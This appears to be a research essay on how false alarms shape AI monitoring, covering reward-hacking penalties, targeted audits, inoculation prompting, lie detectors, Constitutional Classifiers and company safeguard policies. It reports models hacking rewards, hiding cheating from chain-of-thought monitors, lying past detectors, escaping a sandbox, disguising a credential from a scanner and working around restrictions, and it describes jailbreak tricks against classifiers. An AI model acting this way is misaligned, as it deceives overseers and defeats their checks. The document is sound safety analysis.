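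Strong penalties brought a different risk. In one setting, Wong and colleagues made the penalty proportional to the probe's score, with a maximum of twice the reward for a correct solution, and the model collapsed into giving useless answers in 40% of runs. In the example they describe, nearly all the flagged rollouts were false positives. A flagged honest attempt earned less reward than an unflagged useless answer, so training favored the useless answer. Overall, only 12 of 670 runs collapsed, and two of those had a different cause.

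Despite these dangers, the researchers recommend a threshold that catches many failures and accepts many false alarms. In their medical chat task, for example, the probe's loose threshold flagged 48% of answers that were not failures. Discarding everything it flagged and using easier questions still reduced agreement with patients' wrong diagnoses by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The model's medical performance fell by only 1.2 points. When training data is plentiful and a wrong flag only removes a rollout, even a false-positive rate near 50% may be tolerable.

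### Checking where a hack gains most

A developer can avoid many wrong penalties by confirming flags before acting on them. If a stronger check costs too much to run on every rollout, the developer has to decide where to use it. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases that decision on the formula for the advantage.

Take a group of K attempts in which k pass the ordinary tests and the rest fail. If a hack is among those that pass, its advantage is

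√[(K − 1)(K − k) / (K × k)]

For a group of 16, this gives:

| Attempts that pass | Advantage of an uncaught hack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.68 |
| 8 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0 |

When a hack is the only one of a group of 16 attempts at a prompt to pass, it scores far above the group's average, so training reinforces it strongly. If all 16 pass, they all score the same and training doesn't reinforce the hack. Checks are therefore most useful where few other attempts at the same prompt pass. Li and colleagues check whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until the budget runs out.

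The reward for a caught hack also affects what the model learns. If every passing attempt in a group is a hack and the check lowers their rewards to 0.5, the reward for failure, all the rewards in the group are equal and the model learns nothing from it. Giving each caught hack −2.5 instead exactly reverses the advantages, so training discourages hacking as strongly as it would have encouraged it had the hacks not been caught.

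They tested the method in the coding environment of Wong and colleagues, starting from a model that already hacked in 24% of rollouts. They trained it for 40 more steps, with a budget to check a third of the passing solutions. In every setting below, a caught hack received a reward of −2.5.

| Solutions checked | Hacking in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Random single solutions | 46% to 56% |
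| Random whole groups | 36% to 52% |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | Near zero |

Targeting checks at the groups with the fewest passes removed hacking within about ten steps in all three runs and used about half as many checks as either random method. At first, between 55% and 63% of the targeted checks caught a hack, compared with about 45% of the checks on random groups. Checking 20% of passing solutions was enough, but checking 10% left hacking above 40%. When caught hacks received a reward of 0.5 instead of −2.5, targeted checks did no better than checks on random groups.

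The analysis assumes that the stronger check makes no errors that the model could learn to exploit. This was reasonable in the coding task, where the check was the problem's real test suite. But if the check did make mistakes, the method would make false alarms unusually harmful. Suppose a hard problem has one correct solution among 16 attempts. The method checks that group first, and a false alarm would change the solution's advantage from +3.75 to −3.75, so training would strongly discourage the model from repeating its only success.

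This danger grows as hacks become rarer. If 20% of rollouts are correct solutions and 0.1% are hacks, about one passing solution in 200 is a hack. A check with a false-positive rate of 1% would penalize about two correct solutions for every hack it caught. The experiments don't cover this case, because hacking was already common when they began.

### Repairing the task or stopping the run

A developer can also respond to flags without changing any rewards. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, OpenAI, March 2025) describes a monitor that read an advanced model's reasoning and actions during training. The model had found two ways to skip tests, both of which worked in nearly every coding task. The monitor caught 95% of these hacks, and the hacking rate dropped sharply once people had fixed the underlying bugs.

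When developers use alarms to find loopholes and repair them, a false alarm takes some of an engineer's time, but the innocent rollout keeps its reward. A true alarm can lead to a repair that closes a loophole in thousands of tasks, so the developer only needs to catch enough hacks to notice the bug. Repairing only the loopholes that the monitor finds may have a subtle drawback, because it leaves the others for the model to discover. Baker and colleagues describe this as a very slight pressure toward hacks the monitor can't see, but they had found no evidence of the effect.

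For some tasks, changing the mix of problems is more useful than fixing a bug. When Wong and colleagues replaced difficult coding problems with easier ones, the share of unmonitored runs that learned to hack fell from 100% to 60%, and those that still learned to hack started about 70 steps later. This fits the condition for honest work to earn more reward than hacking, since a higher solve rate means a smaller penalty is enough.

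Stopping the run is too drastic a response to a single flag. The number of flags per step is more informative. The monitor that catches 85% of hacks and flags 5% of innocent rollouts raises about 13 flags in a batch of 256 with no hacks. If the developer stops at 24 or more, and the false alarms are independent, false alarms alone would stop a 400-step run about once. The average number of flags would reach 24 when about 5% of rollouts were hacks. Pooling the flags from ten steps, with a limit three standard deviations above the number expected without hacks, would lower that prevalence to about 1.6%. Nearly four in five flags would still be false at that point, but the total would reach the limit on average.

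In practice the developer would need wider margins, because false alarms can cluster by prompt and the false-positive rate can drift during training.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting avoids false alarms because it treats every rollout alike and needs no monitor. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts allowing the model to hack, then removes it when the model goes into use. The developer hopes the model will associate hacking with that permission rather than learn to cheat in general.

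*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models that learned to hack coding tasks also became misaligned elsewhere. For example, they reasoned about harmful goals and sabotaged safety research. When a prompt presented hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked but did not develop the broader misalignment. This technique, called inoculation prompting, was the most reliable of the remedies Anthropic tested for preventing that misalignment.

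Jose and Stastny reproduced this with Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so only a hack could pass. With a prompt that included "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the model learned to hack almost every time, yet it scored about as well on tests of misalignment as models that never hacked. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit, so the effect may depend on the model or the environment. Models trained on 56,000 synthetic documents with the same message before reinforcement learning produced favorable descriptions of reward hacking, but after learning to hack they became more misaligned than models that learned to hack without the documents.

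Inoculation is much less reliable at stopping the hacking itself. In the December 2025 experiment with Qwen3-4B, after the researchers removed the prompt, the model hacked little in some runs and almost all the time in others. The prompt that reduced hacking most also damaged coding ability most. Khalifa and colleagues compared inoculation with penalties on a number puzzle, using a model that had already learned to hack from examples. Both brought hacking below 20%. Inoculation worked faster, but the model's ability to solve the puzzles recovered better with penalties. The penalties relied on knowing which rollouts were hacks, so they included none of the false alarms that a real monitor would raise.

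The misalignment may also return when the model's input resembles its training. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned models on examples of bad behavior together with inoculation prompts. The models passed ordinary tests, but prompts resembling the inoculation prompt could bring out misaligned answers, even when those prompts were harmless or had the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller when models trained on their own outputs, which is closer to reinforcement learning, but it didn't disappear.

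Inoculation and monitoring therefore address different harms. A developer worried mainly that a model will generalize from cheating to sabotage may prefer inoculation, especially if its monitor raises many false alarms. But a developer that wants the model to do the tasks honestly still has to find or prevent the hacks.

### When the model responds to the test

The calculations borrowed from medicine assume that a test doesn't affect the condition it detects. But training changes a model at every step, and if flags lower the model's reward, it can learn to avoid the flags instead of the behavior.

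Baker and colleagues rewarded a coding agent only if it passed the tests and did not trigger a monitor of its chain of thought. At first, the agent produced more honest solutions and cheated no more than before. With further training, it still cheated at a significant rate, but the monitor's recall fell to near zero. Without a separate measure of cheating, the developers would have seen the flags disappear and might have concluded that the problem was solved.

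The monitor's operating point can therefore become outdated while the threshold stays the same. If recall falls as low as the false-positive rate, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a flag carries no information at all. (The next section covers companies' policies on using flags in rewards.)

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) shows how much the true-positive rate matters. Cundy and Gleave trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of truthful and deceptive answers, using a lie detector based on the model's activations to help score them. A lie the detector missed scored 2 points, the truth scored 1, and a lie it caught scored −1.

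If the model couldn't adapt, a lie would earn an average reward of 2 − 3 × TPR, so honesty would earn more once the detector caught more than a third of lies. In the experiment, the threshold was about 70% to 75%. Below it, models trained with GRPO ended up lying in more than 85% of their answers, and above it they became mostly honest. The threshold was higher than a third because training reinforces the lies that succeed instead of sampling lies at random.

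This makes a very low false-positive rate risky. The detector caught about 68% of lies at a rate of 0.1%, which is on the dangerous side of the boundary, and about 91% at a rate of 1%. In the setup the study models, flagged answers go to an expert, so a false alarm adds a review but doesn't punish an honest answer. For every 100,000 honest answers, the safer threshold would require about 1,000 reviews instead of 100. Those 900 extra reviews are a modest amount of work for avoiding a model that has learned to lie.

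The boundary will differ in other settings, since this study used one dataset of fairly simple lies, and half of the paired answers were deceptive. Keeping the model close to an honest starting version also reduced lying, even with the weaker detector. Training on a fixed set of answers instead of the model's own attempts kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave recommend a true-positive rate above 90% and a second monitor that is not used in training.

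A second monitor may not be fully independent of the first, however. In three runs that Wong and colleagues trained against one AI judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. A developer that used one of those three to check the first judge's flags would have had less protection than the judges' original error rates suggested.

Training on false alarms alone can make a monitor worse at detecting real hacks. In one run with a loose threshold, Wong and colleagues penalized a model whenever a probe flagged its rollouts, which at first happened about 60% of the time. The model never learned to hack, so every flag was false. By the end of the run, the probe's recall on a separate set of known hacks had fallen from 89% to 48%, though the run looked like a success because the probe flagged almost nothing. Penalizing honest work had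 taught the model to produce activity that the probe scored as innocent, so the probe would have missed more hacks if the model had later started hacking.

Keeping the monitor out of the reward removes this pressure but doesn't guarantee good detection. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on faulty rewards with no monitor involved. Monitors that later read the models' reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks on average, because the reasoning mostly discussed the stated task. But in the OpenAI experiment, an agent trained without a penalty from the monitor described its cheating openly, and by halfway through training the monitor was catching nearly all of it. The tasks may explain the difference. One of the faults Yan and Hewitt rewarded was writing answers that are too long, which a model can learn to do without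 reasoning about it, whereas rewriting a test takes a deliberate plan.

Their remedy resembles inoculation prompting. An AI model examined rollouts with high and low rewards, inferred what the faulty reward favored, and wrote a description that the researchers added to the training prompts. After training, the models discussed the faulty reward openly in their reasoning, and two measures of how well a monitor could detect the problem rose by 24 and 42 percentage points.

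## How false-alarm costs shape the defences AI companies deploy

A false alarm costs an AI company almost nothing if it only adds a line to a log, but a great deal if it halts a training run. This difference may explain much of how companies use monitors. Companies would then mostly log or review flags from monitors that look for many kinds of misbehavior, and would block answers or stop runs only on flags from monitors that are narrow or that check in stages.

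### From three premises to a limit on false alarms

The argument has three premises:

1. When failures are rare, most flags are false.
2. A false flag costs more when the automatic response to it is more severe.
3. Companies will accept only limited losses in product quality, computing and research time.

Suppose a company monitors N cases a day, nearly all of them innocent, and each false flag costs c. False alarms then cost about N × FPR × c a day. If the company is willing to lose B a day, the highest false-positive rate it can accept is

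FPR = B / (N × c)

The table applies this, using invented costs, to a developer that runs 100,000 rollouts a day and budgets $1,000 a day for false alarms.

| Response to a flag | Cost of a false flag | Highest acceptable false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Write it to a log | 1 cent | 100% |
| Send it to an AI reviewer | 10 cents | 10% |
| Send it to a person | $10 | 0.1% |
| Interrupt an agent's work | $100 | 0.01% |
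| Stop the training run | $100,000 | 0.00001% |

The last rate amounts to one false stop every 100 days. A broad monitor that flags 5% of innocent rollouts can pass its flags to the AI reviewer, but its false-positive rate is 50 times too high for people to read every flag and 500 times too high for interrupting agents. The developer has to raise the threshold and miss more failures, look for a narrower fault that innocent work rarely resembles, or add further checks before interrupting an agent.

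Prevalence hardly affects this limit, because nearly all cases are innocent when failures are rare. But it does affect how many failures the company can catch for its $1,000, which is at most 100 a day at a prevalence of 0.1% and at most one a day at 0.001%.

The second premise is only roughly true. A pause that a user can undo in seconds may do less harm than a ten-minute review, so the harm depends on how hard the response is to reverse as well as how severe it looks. The third premise is even weaker if it means a fixed budget, since a company that fears a missed failure will accept larger losses.

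### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented case is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains these AI models on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. In the first version, which Mrinank Sharma and colleagues described in 2025, one classifier read the user's prompt and another read the model's answer. This version added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the added computing costs and the refusals made this version less practical to deploy. Anthropic's own account is direct evidence for the third premise.

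The first version also had weaknesses. Attackers could scatter fragments of a forbidden question through a long piece of code so that the prompt looked harmless. They could also have the model answer in riddles or use substitute names, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the question. These tricks made the model less capable, by varying amounts. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another.

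Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question as the model writes it. This took 50% more compute than the older design because a larger model had to read the answers. They then added a first-stage classifier that used about a third as much compute as the exchange classifier and passed roughly 10% of traffic on to it. In the final system, an activation probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% to a text classifier, and the system decides whether to refuse based on a weighted average of the two scores.

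Paid testers tried to find jailbreaks for each design, which are prompts that get a model to give answers it should refuse. In the table, an attack counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Production traffic refused | Serious attacks found | Attempts |
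|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, retested | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two text classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Four attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. One attack on the exchange classifier did the same after 100 hours. Nobody in the paid programme got all eight answers from either staged design, though outside experts using automated tools did from the first. About 1,736 hours of testing on the final system revealed one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

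The two-stage design used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. An updated second-stage model and a more efficient pipeline account for a factor of three, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the low-compute first stage. The probe reduced compute by a further factor of eight. If the retested older design added the same 23% to compute as the published one, the final system would add about 0.8%.

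Most of the fall in refusals came before the new architecture. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but their retested version of the older design already refused only 0.073%. They set the older design and the exchange classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. This effectively put a ceiling on false positives, and it held on production traffic, where both flagged less than 0.1%.

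The red-teaming results are encouraging but are based on small counts. If the final system were as easy to break as the older one, testers would have found between three and four serious attacks on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The systems are also harder to compare because they guarded different models, and the questions and payments changed between rounds.

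### Why Anthropic can block on flags that are mostly false

A system that refuses 0.05% of queries refuses 500 in every million. If one query in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with weapons, and the system catches every attempt, then 10 of those refusals are correct and 490 are false alarms, so 98% of the refusals are wrong. Blocking is still worthwhile if helping one attacker is more than 49 times as bad as refusing one innocent request, which is surely true for weapons that could kill thousands.

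A low positive predictive value therefore doesn't rule out a drastic response. Anthropic can use one because it affects few innocent users, and staging the checks keeps that number low with this amount of compute. Refusing everything the probe flags would turn away 5.5% of queries, 110 times as many as the full system does. Cunningham and colleagues say they chose this design because the first stage can flag more traffic if it escalates exchanges instead of refusing them.

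The severity of the response also had a documented influence on how the developers trained the probe. The system scores an answer continuously, and a single flag blocks the rest. The developers therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens in training, so that one odd word couldn't trigger a refusal, and used a training objective that heavily penalized confident false alarms.

False alarms can affect some users much more than the average rate suggests. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. A chemist may have far more than one in 2,000 requests refused, even if the average customer almost never sees a refusal.

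### What carries over to training

The staged design also works well in training. It works partly because the detectors differ. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. Slower checks are easier to use in training because no customer is waiting for an answer, so the developer can hold a rollout back until the check has finished before letting the rollout affect the model.

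The thresholds used for weapons classifiers carry over less well to monitors for reward hacking. Few ordinary conversations resemble a request for a nerve agent, so a classifier with a false-alarm limit of 0.1% can still catch most attacks. Honest failures in training can look very much like hacks, so a monitor held to the same limit might catch few hacks. Anthropic can also describe weapons content in advance, whereas a model may find a loophole that its developer didn't know existed. And a successful attack on the classifiers has to produce a detailed answer that a classifier can read, while a reward hack may leave only an ordinary-looking patch.

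The biggest difference is that a hack that gets past a monitor in training becomes more likely in later rollouts, because the algorithm reinforces it, while a user who gets past deployed classifiers leaves the guarded model unchanged. One serious attack in 198,000 attempts is a good record against people who have to rediscover or share each trick, but in training a single success can start to spread within a few steps. Low refusal rates in deployment are therefore poor evidence that a developer could safely use a similar monitor to set rewards.

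### How OpenAI responds to flags

In March 2026, as Tarre reported, OpenAI's monitor reviewed coding sessions only after they ended. By July, OpenAI had a monitor that could interrupt a session in progress.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built to work alone for long periods spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and posted its results on a public website. In another case, the model split an access credential into two disguised pieces so that a security scanner wouldn't detect it. In response, OpenAI suspended internal access and built a monitor that reads the whole session, pauses it when something looks wrong and alerts the user. If the alarm is false, the user can let the model continue.

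OpenAI calls the first version of these safeguards "deliberately conservative" and says it has since tuned them to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so false alarms did influence the operating point. The pause was acceptable partly because it was easy to undo, which fits a version of the second premise based on reversibility. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate from before or after the tuning, so outsiders can't calculate how much detection it gave up, if any.

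Flags from training and evaluations can have larger consequences. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a multistage monitor that sends a top-priority alert when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. Safety, security and research staff then have 30 minutes to prove that the flag is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI also aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a concern, so about an hour could pass before a pause.

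This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want the work to continue. The number of false pauses depends on how many false top-priority alerts the system raises and what share staff can't clear in time. If the system raised two false alerts a day and staff cleared 90% of them within the half hour, research would stop needlessly about once every five days. The automated stages and the human check make the rule practical. Under the same rule, a broad monitor that raised thousands of top-priority alerts a day would bring research to a standstill.

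OpenAI trains its frontier models without internet access. If monitoring detects that a model in the research environment has reached the internet, the system pages security staff and stops the job automatically, without waiting for a person to act. OpenAI can also order research models to stop producing output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes these current safeguards, and a Japanese news report summarizes them (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). An innocent rollout in a sealed environment should almost never reach the internet, so the argument would lead us to expect a drastic response to such a narrow signal.

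On September 20, an agent working on a search task exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but that staff took 2.5 hours to stop the job. That is far longer than the August rule allows for a top-priority alert, though it's unclear whether this alert had that priority. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. The response to one true alert thus interrupted research for about 11 days, much longer than a false alarm that staff cleared in half an hour.

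### Why OpenAI keeps flags out of rewards

OpenAI's policy is not to feed its monitors' findings into the rewards for individual rollouts, because it says it doesn't want to give models an incentive to hide misbehavior or evade the monitor. That reason would apply even to a monitor that never raised a false alarm, as long as it missed some hacks. From the three premises alone, we might have attributed the policy to false alarms, since a wrong penalty can discourage good work.

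OpenAI also aims not to grade models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. It has acknowledged accidentally grading them in some runs, and it kept the policy afterwards.

Detection and reward are not completely separate. OpenAI's listed alignment measures include improving reward models, the AI models that score behavior in training, so that they better detect and discourage unsafe behavior. Rewards can therefore still reflect a judgment about misconduct. OpenAI distinguishes a grader meant to shape the model from a monitor meant to reveal what the model is doing, but a grader can also raise false alarms.

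### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and OpenAI both use AI monitors to read transcripts of their internal agents' work after the event, and people review what the monitors flag. Both companies test this process on synthetic attacks. A false alarm wastes a reviewer's time but doesn't interrupt the agent's work, so this use of a broad monitor is consistent with the argument. For reward hacking in training, Anthropic uses inoculation prompting, which doesn't require flagging anything. Anthropic uses its narrowest monitor to trigger its most severe automatic response in these cases, which is refusing a customer's request.

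Google DeepMind's approach is harder to classify. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists "Monitoring and Prevention" under AI control, which means measures that limit the harm a model can do even if its goals are bad. It covers safeguards on users' requests and action against users' accounts separately. The Gemini probes are part of a staged defence, but they monitor for misuse by users, so they don't show what Google does when a monitor flags one of its own models during training.

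Across the three companies, false alarms are a documented reason for two choices, Anthropic's staged classifiers and OpenAI's tuning of its session monitor. The claim that they also explain the other practices is an inference. OpenAI might page a person before pausing a run because security teams have always handled alarms that way. Many designs also count as "narrow or staged", so finding examples is weak confirmation. Letting a broad, single-stage monitor stop training runs automatically would be a clear counterexample, and none of these practices is one.

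### Incidents raise the price of a miss

Within weeks, an incident can change the losses a company is willing to accept, although they are treated as fairly stable in the argument. Before July 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and did not monitor some training and other work that involved tools. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. When it found that its upcoming model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended the requirement to all of Astra's work with tools.

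OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing it monitors, close to the 23% that Cunningham and colleagues considered an obstacle to deploying the first Constitutional Classifiers. The comparison is loose because it involves two companies, and research has no customers to put off with higher prices or delays. Still, it suggests that there is no fixed percentage of overhead that a company will tolerate. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI won't pass the cost directly to customers, but overstates the overhead by describing it as a 20% increase in computing during development. The 20% applies only to the inference that OpenAI monitors.

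OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It says the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". These large losses are evidence against the view that the company accepts only limited ones.

Under the cost rule, an incident can have such a large effect because it can raise a developer's estimates of both how common failures are and how bad a miss would be. For the developer with a prevalence of 0.1% who considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even slope is about 10, so the strict threshold is best. If an incident makes the developer triple both estimates, the slope falls to about 1.1. The loose threshold then becomes best, even though it produces 50 times as many false alarms and the monitor itself has not changed.

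*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction. Anthropic called the impact minimal, yet it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This blocks harmless evaluations that need the internet along with dangerous ones, so it is in effect a 100% false-positive rate on one kind of access. A company chooses that when it no longer trusts its monitors to pick out the dangerous cases, or when even a few misses seem intolerable. The argument about false alarms can explain this choice only if it also includes the harm from a miss.

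OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Stopping a run would then depend less on alarms, because it could stop if its developers lacked evidence of safety, even if no monitor had flagged anything. OpenAI describes full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal it is still working toward.

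### Cheaper reviewers, but the same false alarms

Falling prices also weaken the third premise. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If that held for monitoring, an AI reviewer that costs 10 cents per rollout would cost less than a cent a year later, and reading all 100,000 rollouts would cost about $770 a day instead of $10,000.

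Broad monitoring would then be much easier to afford, but people would still have to check what it flagged. In the two-stage example, having the AI reviewer read everything found extra failures at about $4,000 each. If AI review were 13 times cheaper, each would still cost about $2,200, because nearly all the remaining expense comes from people reading extra false alarms. Even with free AI review, each would cost about $2,000. To reduce that cost further, the developer would have to spend some of the savings on a more accurate reviewer or let AI make more of the final decisions.

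Cheaper AI may not reduce the relative cost of monitoring either. If the monitored model and its monitor both become 13 times cheaper, a 20% overhead remains 20%. The overhead falls only if an older, cheaper model can still interpret the newest one's work, which becomes harder as models become able to work for days on problems that few people can follow. Anthropic's saving came mostly from its activation probe rather than from cheaper models.

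### Where hacking is common

True failures are common in some training environments. By the end of Wong and colleagues' unmonitored runs, for example, nearly all of a typical monitor's flags would be true. Discarding flagged rollouts would then remove almost nothing but hacks, and a broad monitor could trigger drastic responses without wasting much honest work. Companies that train on tasks with open loopholes may therefore have less reason to worry about false alarms than companies that monitor ordinary use.

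When a model hacks constantly, a company has less need to act on individual flags, because a loophole that most rollouts exploit is easy to find and repair. OpenAI's reason for keeping monitors out of rewards is no weaker in this case, since frequent hacking gives training many more chances to reinforce the hacks the monitor misses. Even a company with almost no false alarms could therefore be wise to keep the monitor's flags out of the reward.
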